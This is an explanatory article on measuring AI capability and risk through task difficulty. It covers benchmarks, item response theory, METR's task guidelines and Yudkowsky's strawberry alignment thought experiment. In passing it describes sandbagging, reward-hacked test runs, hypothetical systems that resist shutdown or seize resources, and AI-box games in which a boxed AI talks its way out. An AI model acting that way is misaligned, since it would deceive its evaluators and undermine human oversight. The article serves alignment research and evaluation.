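# Task difficulty as a measure of AI capability and risk

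## What does it mean to measure an AI system by the difficulty of its tasks?

Measuring an AI system by the difficulty of its tasks means ranking a set of tasks from easy to hard and describing the system by where in that ranking it starts to fail. Researchers use such measures to track how fast AI is improving. Some also hope to judge, from the difficulty of the tasks it can do, whether a system might be able to cause a catastrophe or is perhaps too weak to worry about yet. Several AI developers already tie their precautions to levels of ability, called capability thresholds. In an older, related thought experiment, an AI system has to copy a strawberry down to its cells, a task so hard that doing it safely would test whether the system behaves well.

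### Averages and scales

Benchmarks are the usual way to test AI systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs in a program or security puzzles. The result is usually one number, the percentage of tasks the system got right.

That percentage depends on the test as much as on the system. Suppose a system solves forty of the fifty tasks in a test, for a score of 80%. If the people who run the test then add fifty tasks that no existing system can solve, the score falls to 40%, although the system hasn't changed. Now suppose that someone had sorted the original fifty tasks by difficulty and found that the system solves nearly everything up to some level and very little above it. The new tasks all lie above that level, so the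 system fails them as expected and the level stays the same.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built a measure with this property. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from twenty benchmarks on eighteen scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Its ratings agreed well with those of five people. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues applied the measure to Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, using about 3,800 questions that made their heaviest demands on natural science. The model got 62% of them right. Its success rate fell along an S-shaped curve as the level rose, crossing 50% at level 4.3, which the researchers took as the model's ability. Adding hundreds of copies of the 699 questions at level 5 would push the average below 40% but leave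 the measured ability at 4.3.

In the simplest version of such a curve, the chance of success depends on the gap between the system's ability, written θ, and the difficulty of the task, written b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get harder. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. With a = 1, a system of ability 4.3 would succeed on about 79% of tasks at level 3 and about 33% of tasks at level 5. So "the point where it starts to fail" is a convention, usually the level at which success and failure are equally likely. A system will fail some tasks below that level and solve some above it.

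The estimate of a system's ability depends on accurate difficulty labels. If someone labels the fifty impossible tasks as easy, the system will seem to fail easy tasks, and its estimated ability will drop. Using a single scale also assumes that a system that can do hard tasks can do easier ones, which is not always true. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Using eighteen scales helps somewhat, because a model can score high on one and low on another.

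### Capability, propensity and alignment

A score of either kind measures what a system is able to do (its capability), not what it tends to do (its propensities). Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity to use one's capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Two systems could therefore have the same place on a difficulty scale even if one is well aligned and the other is badly aligned.

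An alignment-relevant capability is an ability that bears on whether an AI system could cause catastrophic harm or help prevent it. Examples include working for days without supervision, breaking into computer networks, and doing AI research, including research on alignment itself. The term refers only to ability, so a system that is good at finding security holes has the same capability whether it reports the holes or exploits them.

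The difference between capability and propensity shows up in the mathematics too. As Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is the best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, and both may be perfectly able to do the multiplication. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower and an upper limit in place of the single difficulty b. Writing σ for the S-shaped function above, and letting θ now stand for the strength of the tendency, the chance of success is proportional to

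σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ))

which is high between the limits and falls away on both sides. Move the upper limit to infinity and the formula turns back into the one for capability. Capability is the special case in which there is no such thing as too much.

To test this, the researchers pushed six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that lack of ability would not explain the failures. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendency and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that conduct should be measured separately from capability. However, the tendencies were mild (one was a preference for red over blue), and measuring them is very different from measuring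 whether a system would, for example, resist being switched off.

Safety testing has historically concentrated on capabilities, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says evaluators need to test both what dangerous things a system can do and its propensity to do them, since the likelihood of harm depends on that propensity. It also warns that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

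### Getting a system to show what it can do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". The word "tried" makes this definition hard to apply, because a system may fail a task for reasons other than inability. It may have lacked a tool, run out of computing budget, or refused because the task looked criminal. It may even have performed below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

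Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance, so that its failures can't be explained by something other than a lack of ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is done at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems out of concern that humanity could lose control of them. The testers connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. They try the combination on a small practice set and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Then they run the system six times on each task of a larger set and check afterwards whether it had enough computing budget. They also look for runs where the system scored points without doing the task, which would overstate its ability, and human reviewers examine the suspicious ones. The process takes at least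 one to two weeks.

A clean success is better evidence than a failure, because it shows that the system has the ability, while a failure shows only that this set-up, on this budget, did not bring it out. This matters a great deal for inability arguments, in which someone argues that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm would require.

### Hard tasks, dangerous abilities and hard alignment

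"Difficulty" has more than one meaning in this field, and the meanings are easy to confuse. A task's difficulty is how demanding it is, and any claim about it needs to specify for whom the task is difficult and how that difficulty was measured.

A task's difficulty is separate from how dangerous it is for an AI system to be able to do it. METR's *Desiderata*, a set of guidelines for people who design test tasks, advises against using an International Mathematical Olympiad exam. The exam is extremely hard for almost everyone, but it "may not indicate real-world abilities", and METR would rather have a nasty bug from somebody's personal programming project. The same guidelines suggest a test task of building a phishing website that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange. That is probably routine work for a web developer, but it would be quite useful to a thief.

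How dangerous an ability is also depends on the circumstances in which it is used. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compare two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 and the later GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more, and one may judge it less safe because GPT-2 could not produce a weapon design. But the skill that would help GPT-5 design a weapon would also help it teach chemistry. Yu and colleagues borrow from safety engineering and treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% reduced safety to the share of tests passed or failed. They add that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Similarly, a system that moves from difficulty level 2 to level 4 has not necessarily become twice as dangerous.

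Difficulty can also refer to alignment itself. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* defines this as the complexity and effort involved in making an AI system's behaviour and objectives conform with human values, well enough to deal with the risks of unaligned systems. At level 1 of its scale, powerful systems behave well with hardly any special work. At level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. Level 6 requires tools that inspect a system's inner workings, and at level 10 the problem has no solution. The levels are guesses about how hard the researchers' job is, not results from testing AI systems.

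According to the essay, the alignment researcher Jan Leike and colleagues think people don't need a method that works for arbitrarily powerful systems, only one good enough to align a system that can take over alignment research. On that view, a system's success at very hard tasks could be good news.

### Why a difficulty score might signal danger

These distinctions raise two questions. The first is whether task difficulty measures capability or partly something else, such as how tedious a task is for people. The second is whether capability measured this way indicates risk. Someone could reasonably accept task difficulty as a measure of capability but not of risk.

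METR's early task guidelines express the hope that task difficulty can measure both capability and risk. METR's *Bounty*, a call for test tasks that was online by early 2024, asked for tasks that would together give a fairly continuous measure of an AI agent's ability to get things done in the world. The tasks were to span a wide enough range of difficulty that an agent succeeding at most of them would quite probably pose a catastrophic risk, and an agent making very little progress on any of them would be very unlikely to. METR offered $200 for a good specification and, for a finished task, about three times what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.

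One reason to test general ability, rather than testing for particular crimes, comes from METR. It reasoned that if an agent can carry out many kinds of expert projects that last several days, in software, security, research or business, it is hard to show that the agent is safe by ruling out specific harmful scenarios, because there would always be another one to consider.

Much of the detailed advice in METR's *Desiderata* serves this plan. The ideal task takes a professional six to eight hours. Difficulties should be spread fairly evenly, so that evaluators can extrapolate from gradual gains. Agents should get stuck for different reasons on different tasks, because otherwise one small improvement might unlock all of them. Much of the difficulty should come from mundane problems like messy data or a broken software installation. Ideally, either success on a task is scary or failure is comforting.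 Tasks should also look innocent, so that agents don't refuse them and leave their abilities unmeasured. For example, an agent may well decline to strip the safety training from a model that refuses to help with crimes. The guidelines therefore propose a harmless substitute, in which the agent must retrain a model that refuses to talk about mathematics until the model can pass a basic maths test.

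A low score is stronger evidence that an agent is safe than a high score is that it will cause harm. An agent that gets nowhere with ordinary computer work, after a serious effort at elicitation, would presumably also get nowhere with a long hacking campaign. A low score could still miss an agent's skill at persuasion, however. METR considered persuasion relevant to many threats but very hard to score objectively, so it was unlikely to accept tasks that test it. For a high-scoring agent to cause harm, it must be inclined to do so or somebody must direct it to, and the safeguards around it must fail.

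The guidelines expected a probable catastrophic risk under a condition that leading systems have since come close to meeting, which casts some doubt on that expectation. METR (2026) lists the guidelines among its accounts of how it selected tasks for its later measure, the time horizon, which rates a system by how long its tasks take skilled people. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called even its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", and in May it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

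METR was worried about an agent that could do expert projects lasting several days, but the tasks it asked for in the guidelines were to take no more than about ten hours. An agent can pass nearly all of those tasks and still be unable to do the longer work METR was worried about. This is a more ordinary explanation than that these systems really are that dangerous, though the lack of a catastrophe so far would not refute that conclusion, since a risk can be high without coming true.

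## Why was copying a strawberry proposed as a test of alignment?

METR's test tasks take a professional a few hours, whereas nobody has ever done the strawberry task. It requires an AI system to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells but not down to the molecules, and then do nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the task. He expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless somebody learns to align it first, and he wanted an example that involved no moral puzzles but would still be extremely hard to give safely to a powerful AI system.

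### What the task demands

Yudkowsky explained his reasons to the podcast host Sam Harris in a conversation that appears in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). When Harris asked why Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics wouldn't keep AI safe, Yudkowsky replied that people who look for a cleverly worded rule are mistaken about which part of the problem is difficult. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would force a system to invent its own biotechnology, but it is clearly physically possible. He thought that getting the strawberries onto the plate "without destroying the whole damned universe" was 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%.

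Copying a strawberry could lead to a catastrophe if the system cares only about whether the strawberries end up on the plate, because anything that makes this slightly more certain is then worth doing. It might build other AI systems to help, stop people from switching it off, or put up giant fortresses around the plate. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a sufficiently intelligent system told only to fetch coffee would resist being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He also doubts that current training methods can give a system the goal its makers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people ended up with hundreds of other goals instead.

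Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), says the task tests three things. The system must be capable to copy a strawberry at the level of cells. If it copies a strawberry rather than doing something else, people have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Soares describes a corrigible system as one that has little impact on the world, acts conservatively and allows people to shut it down. He acknowledges that the system could instead stop because it is very well aligned with the human idea of what counts as doing nothing.

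Soares uses a story to explain why success at easier tasks doesn't reassure him. A fictional company called OpenMind trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions correctly, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and it stops behaving well. Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones people want.

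This prediction relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. People became clever enough to understand that evolution had selected them for passing on their genes, and then invented condoms. As one reply to Soares points out, building AI will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and we can't tell from this example alone which ones matter. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the differences are decisive because evolution could shape only how people learn, while AI training acts directly on what the system values. Experiments can show whether behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder, but so far only on tasks much easier than copying a strawberry.

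### Pivotal acts

MIRI used the strawberry task as a stand-in for a "pivotal act", which *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky coined the term, but people now tend to use it more loosely. According to AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?*, it typically refers to using a powerful AI to greatly reduce the risk from AI, usually by delaying progress or preventing others from building dangerous systems. The looser usage might even cover a human attack on a single AI lab, which Yudkowsky's meaning excludes because he had in mind only acts that involve powerful AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed.

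A less drastic example from Arbital is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each week of real time would give the copies about 190 years to work on alignment.

An achievement can be extremely hard without being pivotal. According to Arbital, curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would leave the alignment problem unsolved.

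The hope was that one limited act would be easier for an AI to do safely than running the whole future. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives several reasons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work.) A system with a limited task can ask its users when something is ambiguous. The task ends, and the system doesn't need to be as powerful as possible to finish it. Finding a safe way to do one thing may also be simpler than working out everything that humans value.

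The strawberry task was supposed to need about as much power as a pivotal act while being just as limited. AISafety.info reasons that if a technique could reliably get an AI to do the task without side effects, people could plausibly use that AI for a pivotal act. The comparison is a judgement, since nobody has measured the difficulty of either. Using AI for a pivotal act is also controversial. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that aiming for a unilateral act would create distrust and fuel the race between AI labs. Someone who agrees with Critch can still use the strawberry task as a test, but has less reason to choose a task of exactly that difficulty.

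### What difficulty contributes

The example later prompted someone on an internet forum to ask about task difficulty more generally. They understood the task to have been chosen roughly because duplicating strawberries is really hard. If so, they reasoned, the difficulty of a task is evidence about the risk from an AI that can do it, and they asked whether anyone had looked into this in more depth.

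The strawberry task doesn't fully support this lesson, because difficulty covers only the first of Soares's three demands. Suppose one system makes two strawberries and stops, while another makes two equally good ones and then seizes all the farmland in California to make more. Both have done the same hard task, so they would get the same difficulty score.

Difficulty still has a purpose in the test. If a kitchen robot is told to put two ordinary strawberries from the fridge on a plate, and it does so and stops, this isn't very reassuring, because the robot probably couldn't have done anything terrible. Restraint is much better evidence of alignment in a system that had the ability to do harm. The difficulty of the task is meant to ensure that the system has that ability.

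### Would an aligned system pass?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised several objections in his replies to Soares. One is that even an aligned system would probably fail the test, which requires it to stop after copying the strawberry. Roughly 155,000 people die every day, and a system that can invent new biotechnology could presumably save many of them. If it cared about people, it would be unlikely to stop.

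That is a good objection if "aligned" means sharing human values in general. But Soares recommends giving the first AGI systems simple, limited goals, because he thinks the whole of human values would be prohibitively difficult to give them as a goal. He wants such a system to do what it was asked and then stop, and being kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

Turner's other objection is stronger. He doubts that training can produce a mind that wants one odd thing and nothing else. He thinks training builds habits of thought that steer a system towards certain results, so the habits that produced the first strawberry would tend to produce another. Even an AI meant to breed a single puppy, he thinks, would find a way to breed a second, and would realise that it had to keep existing to do so. Turner thinks an AI that makes lots of dogs would be far easier to build than one that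 solves the strawberry problem, since we know from people that minds can come to care about dogs.

If Turner is right, the strawberry task could be harder than the alignment problem that people need to solve. Soares's own standard of safety gives this some support, since he is happy to call an AGI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A system that made extra strawberries would fail the strawberry test but could still easily meet that standard.

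Pope has a similar objection to narrow goals. He argues that nobody could raise a child to value only duplicating a strawberry, and that there may be no way to train an AI like that either. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, most easily instils behaviour that appears often in the training data. That data has many examples of people helping each other but almost none of people copying strawberries cell by cell. Pope would therefore train a system on broad aims, such as following instructions, doing scientific research and not disrupting things, and then have it copy the strawberry under human supervision. He also doubts that we should want a method that works equally well for every goal, since someone could use it to make an AI obsessed with paperclips.

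Pope says that this wouldn't count as strawberry alignment, because his system would have many other values. But it could still pass the test as Soares describes it, because the three demands concern what the system does. A system that follows instructions might make two strawberries and stop because it was asked to. Chatbots already do small jobs this way. So Pope has a strong case against requiring that the strawberries be the system's only goal, but a much weaker one against the test itself. He and Soares disagree about whether a system would keep following instructions if it became far more capable.

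### "Nothing else", and a cup of coffee

Another person who replied to Soares found the example confusing because it was unclear what "nothing else" ruled out. The atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and the system will probably need new machinery. Even if it does all its research in simulation, the computers use electricity and someone has to print the DNA.

A defender of the task answered that "nothing else" means that the AI doesn't steer the wider world or directly change it on a large scale. People could put the necessary resources in a room, or a football stadium if a room is too small, for the AI to use. The forum comment *What is wrong with the CIV IV example?* similarly suggests giving the system a budget. An aligned AI should either copy the strawberry within the budget or reply that it can't.

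A budget limits matter and energy well but influence less well, because persuading somebody takes very little of either. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky describes two games in which he played an AI locked in a box and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. He used only text chat, and offered one gatekeeper $10 and the other $20 if they kept him in. Both let him out. Two games with volunteers aren't strong evidence about real systems, especially as he has never revealed what he typed. But an AI that talked its way out of the stadium would have used almost none of its budget, so the rules would need to limit what it may say and to whom.

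The person who found the example confusing suggested a replacement called the Wozniak test. In this test, a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with whatever tools are there. Anyone can easily check whether the robot affected anything outside the home. They argued that if Yudkowsky is right about alignment, making the coffee should be as difficult to get right as copying the strawberries.

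The defender disagreed, because the coffee robot can be far less intelligent. People fully understand the job and can watch every step of it. They could even make the coffee by remote control, using a camera on the robot. This seems right, and it fits Yudkowsky's own remark about coffee, which was about a system intelligent enough to resist being switched off. A robot with only enough ability to make coffee wouldn't do that. The Wozniak test has a clearer goal and boundary than the strawberry task, but it drops the first demand, and without that, meeting the other two shows very little.

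### A hundred years of laboratory work

The case for strawberries also assumes that an AI would need a dangerous level of intelligence to copy them. In a separate forum discussion, one participant argued that people already know roughly what making two identical strawberries would involve. Their plan goes like this:

1. Obtain fertilised strawberry ovules (the parts of the flower that become seeds) that are genetically identical and nearly identical physically.
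2. Learn to grow them into fruit away from the plant, as researchers have partly done with tomatoes.
3. Cut the strawberry's genome down to the bare minimum and keep light, temperature and hormones under tight control.
4. Fix whatever goes wrong until the fruit comes out the same every time, then grow two.

Both this plan and the participant's estimate that it would take a thousand people a hundred years are guesses. Much of those 100,000 person-years would be spent learning millions of small facts about strawberries, and the work would not depend on a single brilliant idea. Someone else objected that tiny differences between growing cells would become large ones, so the researchers would have to measure and correct the fruit as it grew. The first participant agreed that the researchers would probably need to control growth even more finely than cell by cell.

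Even so, the argument shows that calling the task hard is ambiguous. A task can be hard because it needs a new idea or because it needs an enormous amount of ordinary work. It can also be hard to supervise. If copying a strawberry mainly takes ordinary work, many fairly limited AI systems might manage it over many years, with people checking the results. That would be a great achievement, but it wouldn't show that anyone could safely direct a single system powerful enough for a pivotal act.

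Two changes would make this workaround harder. One is to set a deadline, since a system that did a century of research in a month would have to be very capable, or at least very fast. The other is to require a copy of a particular strawberry. Yudkowsky has also described the task this way, asking for a second strawberry that looks the same as the first under an ordinary microscope. The laboratory plan produces two matching strawberries of the researchers' own design rather than a copy of a given strawberry.

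### Why nobody can run the test

No existing AI system can make the strawberries, so giving one the task today would not show whether it would stop after making them.

A system that could copy a strawberry cell by cell would be dangerous to test. Yudkowsky's central worry is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a powerful misaligned system may not leave anyone to try again. A failed strawberry test could be that kind of mistake. Practising on weaker systems is safer, but Soares objects that a weak system's good behaviour may not last as its abilities grow. Even an apparent success would be hard to confirm, because examiners would have to compare the two strawberries cell by cell and decide how long the system must do nothing before it has passed.

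The strawberry task is therefore useful mainly for thinking about alignment. To measure current systems, researchers need tasks of known difficulty that those systems sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

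## How can the difficulty of a task be given a number?

Researchers put a number on difficulty in five main ways. They can measure how much effort a task takes people, calculate its difficulty from the structure of the task, infer it from which AI systems succeed, rate the abilities that the task requires, or predict it from the task's description. The same task can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

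### Timing and counting people

The most intuitive method is to time skilled people doing the task. METR's later measure is based on human times for 170 tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) explains that these times describe someone who knows the field but is new to the particular task. The result is in minutes or hours, which makes it easy to understand.

Timing people is expensive, though, and two experts can take very different times over the same job. Liu and colleagues expect this variation to grow as tasks get longer. Some benchmarks use rough categories instead. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, sorts its tasks into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. A five-hour problem and a five-week problem would therefore get the same label. Nobody can time a task that no person has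 done, such as copying a strawberry. Human times on their own also don't show whether the tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems.

Another option is to measure difficulty by how many people succeed. Zhou and colleagues used this idea to space the levels of their eighteen scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a task at level l, or one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They noticed this pattern by comparing knowledge questions with education statistics, then extended it to the other scales, but did not check it by giving the questions to thousands of people.

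Time and success rate can give very different estimates of a task's difficulty. Few people can say "good morning" in Basque, but those who can need only a second. Almost anyone can copy out a telephone directory by hand, but it takes weeks. The success rate also depends on whom the researchers test, since the Basque task is trivial in parts of northern Spain.

### The length of the shortest rule

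The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has tried since the 1990s to calculate difficulty without reference to people. His C-test, first published in 1998, consists of letter series that the test-taker has to continue. A series is easy if a short, fast computer program can generate it and hard if only a long or slow program can.

This builds on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. The letters "ab" repeated a million times have a low complexity, because a tiny program can print them. Two million random letters have a very high one. But no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and it ignores how long the program takes to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version that includes running time and that a computer can calculate:

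Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. The formula measures how hard the program is to find. A solver with no prior knowledge can try all possible programs, giving each one more and more time. It will find the right one within about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. If the program is 10 bits long and runs for 32 steps, the search takes at most about 1,024 × 32 = 32,768 steps, or 2^15, so Kt is 15 bits. Each extra bit of Kt doubles the maximum length of the search.

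Each series in the test must also have only one reasonable answer. The C-test excludes a, b, b, c, c because two about equally simple rules continue it differently. Writing the nth letter n times gives c next, while writing a once and every later letter twice gives d. The test includes a series only if every rule about as short as the best one gives the same continuation, a property that Hernández-Orallo calls unquestionability.

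The programs in the original test were written in a minimal language with no knowledge of the world, in which the names of English kings would have been meaningless strings. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents a new version of the test that replaces this language with a language model, and the programs become ordinary English phrases. A phrase takes more bits the lower the probability the model assigns to it, so one with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. The model processes the start of the series first, which makes relevant phrases more probable, so they take fewer bits. After "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" should not be very improbable. The odd numbers need no phrase because the model continues them without one. Their difficulty comes only from the running time, which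 the test measures by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes.

A weak model can set problems for a much stronger one in this way because it starts with the rule, while the test-taker has to find it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, composed 151 series. A small model, Qwen3-14B, then rated their difficulty, and 51 series passed all the checks. Twelve language models had to give the next five terms of each. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 means that success always fell as difficulty rose and 0 means that the two were unrelated. Based on its fitted curve, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had less than a one-in-three chance of success above about 190 bits, and the hardest series reached 380 bits. The scale therefore extends well beyond what current models can do, though it has few series in that range.

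Cruder measures did nearly as well. The improbability of the visible part of the series alone gave a correlation of −0.68. Leaving out the running time, which was Levin's addition, gave −0.78, so including it made almost no difference here. The result supports the idea that tasks with complicated rules are harder, but 51 series are too few to show that this exact formula is right.

The numbers also depend on the model used to calculate them. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, could certify only 32 series and tended to rate the same series as harder, because many of the phrases that helped the larger model didn't help it. Each number is also only an upper limit, since somebody might find a phrase that gives a lower one. The test is in English and mostly reflects Western culture. Its biggest limitation is that it contains only series. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a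 next step, but those are still far less complex than a software project.

### Reading ability off a curve

Once tasks have difficulty numbers, researchers can plot a system's success rate against them. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) calls this plot an agent characteristic curve and defines capability as the area under it. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing above, the area is 3. Most curves fall gradually, but if the fall is symmetrical, the area is still roughly the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time, because the tasks it solves above that difficulty offset those it fails below it.

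In one example, a simple learning agent has an average success rate of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding impossible tasks would lower only the average success rate.

Two agents with the same area under their curves can be very different. Suppose one solves everything up to difficulty 3 and another solves half of everything up to difficulty 6, so both have a capability of 3. Burden and Hernández-Orallo would call the first agent more general because it has no gaps among the easy tasks, and they measure this by the steepness of the curve. But if a task of difficulty 5 were dangerous, the second agent would be more worrying. The whole curve is therefore worth looking at, not only the area.

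They also tried a very simple definition, in which the difficulty of a small grid is the chance that an agent moving at random fails to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. This is easy to calculate and needs no human test-takers. However, it stops being useful once the random agent almost always fails, because all harder grids then have a difficulty close to 1. Most useful work has the same problem. For example, random typing almost never produces a working program, whether the program is ten lines long or ten thousand.

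### Inferring difficulty from who succeeds

Item response theory (IRT) takes a different approach and estimates difficulty from results. It comes from educational testing, where different students often sit different exams. All it needs is a table of which test-takers solved which tasks. In its simplest form, IRT sets the steepness a of the S-shaped success curve to 1 for every task, which leaves only the ability θ and the difficulty b:

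p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system with an ability of 1 has a 0.88 probability of succeeding on a task of difficulty −1, where its ability exceeds the difficulty by 2. The probability falls to 0.50 on a task of difficulty 1, where the two are equal, and to 0.12 on a task of difficulty 3, where the difficulty exceeds its ability by 2.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the table. If a system solves eight tasks out of ten, the system may be good or the tasks may be easy, and other systems' results on the same tasks help to show which. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted this formula to results from seventeen benchmarks, covering 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, each a combination of a model and the software around it. When they paired successful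 attempts with failed ones, the successful attempt had the larger gap between ability and difficulty in 93.7% of pairs. That is a good fit, but they measured it on the same results they used to make the estimates.

A common extension gives each task its own value of a, called its discrimination, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. A task with high discrimination sharply separates strong systems from weak ones. For the system with an ability of 1, the chance of success on a task of difficulty 3 is 2% if a is 2 and 27% if a is 0.5. On a task of difficulty −1, the chances are 98% and 73%. If a is zero, every system has a 50% chance, so results on the task give no information about ability.

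Since only the gap matters, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so a difficulty of 3 means nothing by itself. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero, but then the numbers depend on which systems took part. If researchers add much stronger systems and recalculate, the average rises and every task gets a lower number. Zhou and colleagues criticise IRT for this dependence because AI systems change so fast that the estimates soon go out of date.

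IRT also provides very little information about tasks that no system has solved. The results show that such a task is hard, but not whether it is slightly or vastly beyond the best system. These are often the tasks people most want to know about when thinking about future risks.

Another problem is that b reflects anything that makes systems fail, including tasks that are impossible as written and graders that reject correct answers. Krsteski and Meyer mention an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that systems often failed. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. A difficulty scale built from systems' results on these tasks would rate some broken tasks as hard.

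### Rating what a task demands

The scales of Zhou and colleagues do not depend on how other systems perform, because a language model rates each task by a written rubric before anyone attempts it. Eleven of the scales concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five concern areas of knowledge. The remaining two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. One is how unusual the task is, since a system may have memorised a common question. The other is how much work the task involves. For example, a system that gets simple additions right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time if a test puts ten of them in one question and requires all ten answers to be correct.

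Each task gets a profile of demands, and each system gets a matching profile of abilities. In a four-scale example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. A single difficulty number could predict the failure but wouldn't show which ability was too low.

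To measure one ability, the researchers have to limit the effect of the others. A system might fail a logic puzzle because it doesn't know enough chemistry. So when they calculate the success rate at level 3 of logical reasoning, for instance, they count only tasks that demand no more than level 3 of any other ability.

The profiles help explain why one model can score very differently on tests that are all supposed to measure reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 61.8% on the easy part of a mathematics olympiad benchmark, 13.3% on the hard part, and 59.1% on GPQA (difficult science questions). The model's abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5, whereas typical GSM8K problems need levels of 0 to 2 and the hard olympiad problems need around 4 or 5. GPQA needs less reasoning than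 the easy olympiad problems but much more knowledge of science. Zhou and colleagues compared the demands of the twenty benchmarks in their collection with what the benchmarks' makers claimed to measure. No benchmark covered the claimed abilities well while keeping other demands low.

The researchers also tested whether the ratings predict success on individual questions. For each of fifteen language models, they trained a simple statistical program to turn a question's ratings into a probability that the model would answer correctly. They measured how often a question the model got right had received a higher probability than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question's text also scored 0.84 on familiar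 tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped considerably more than that of the ratings-based predictions on new benchmarks. The ratings-based probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about four percentage points even on new benchmarks.

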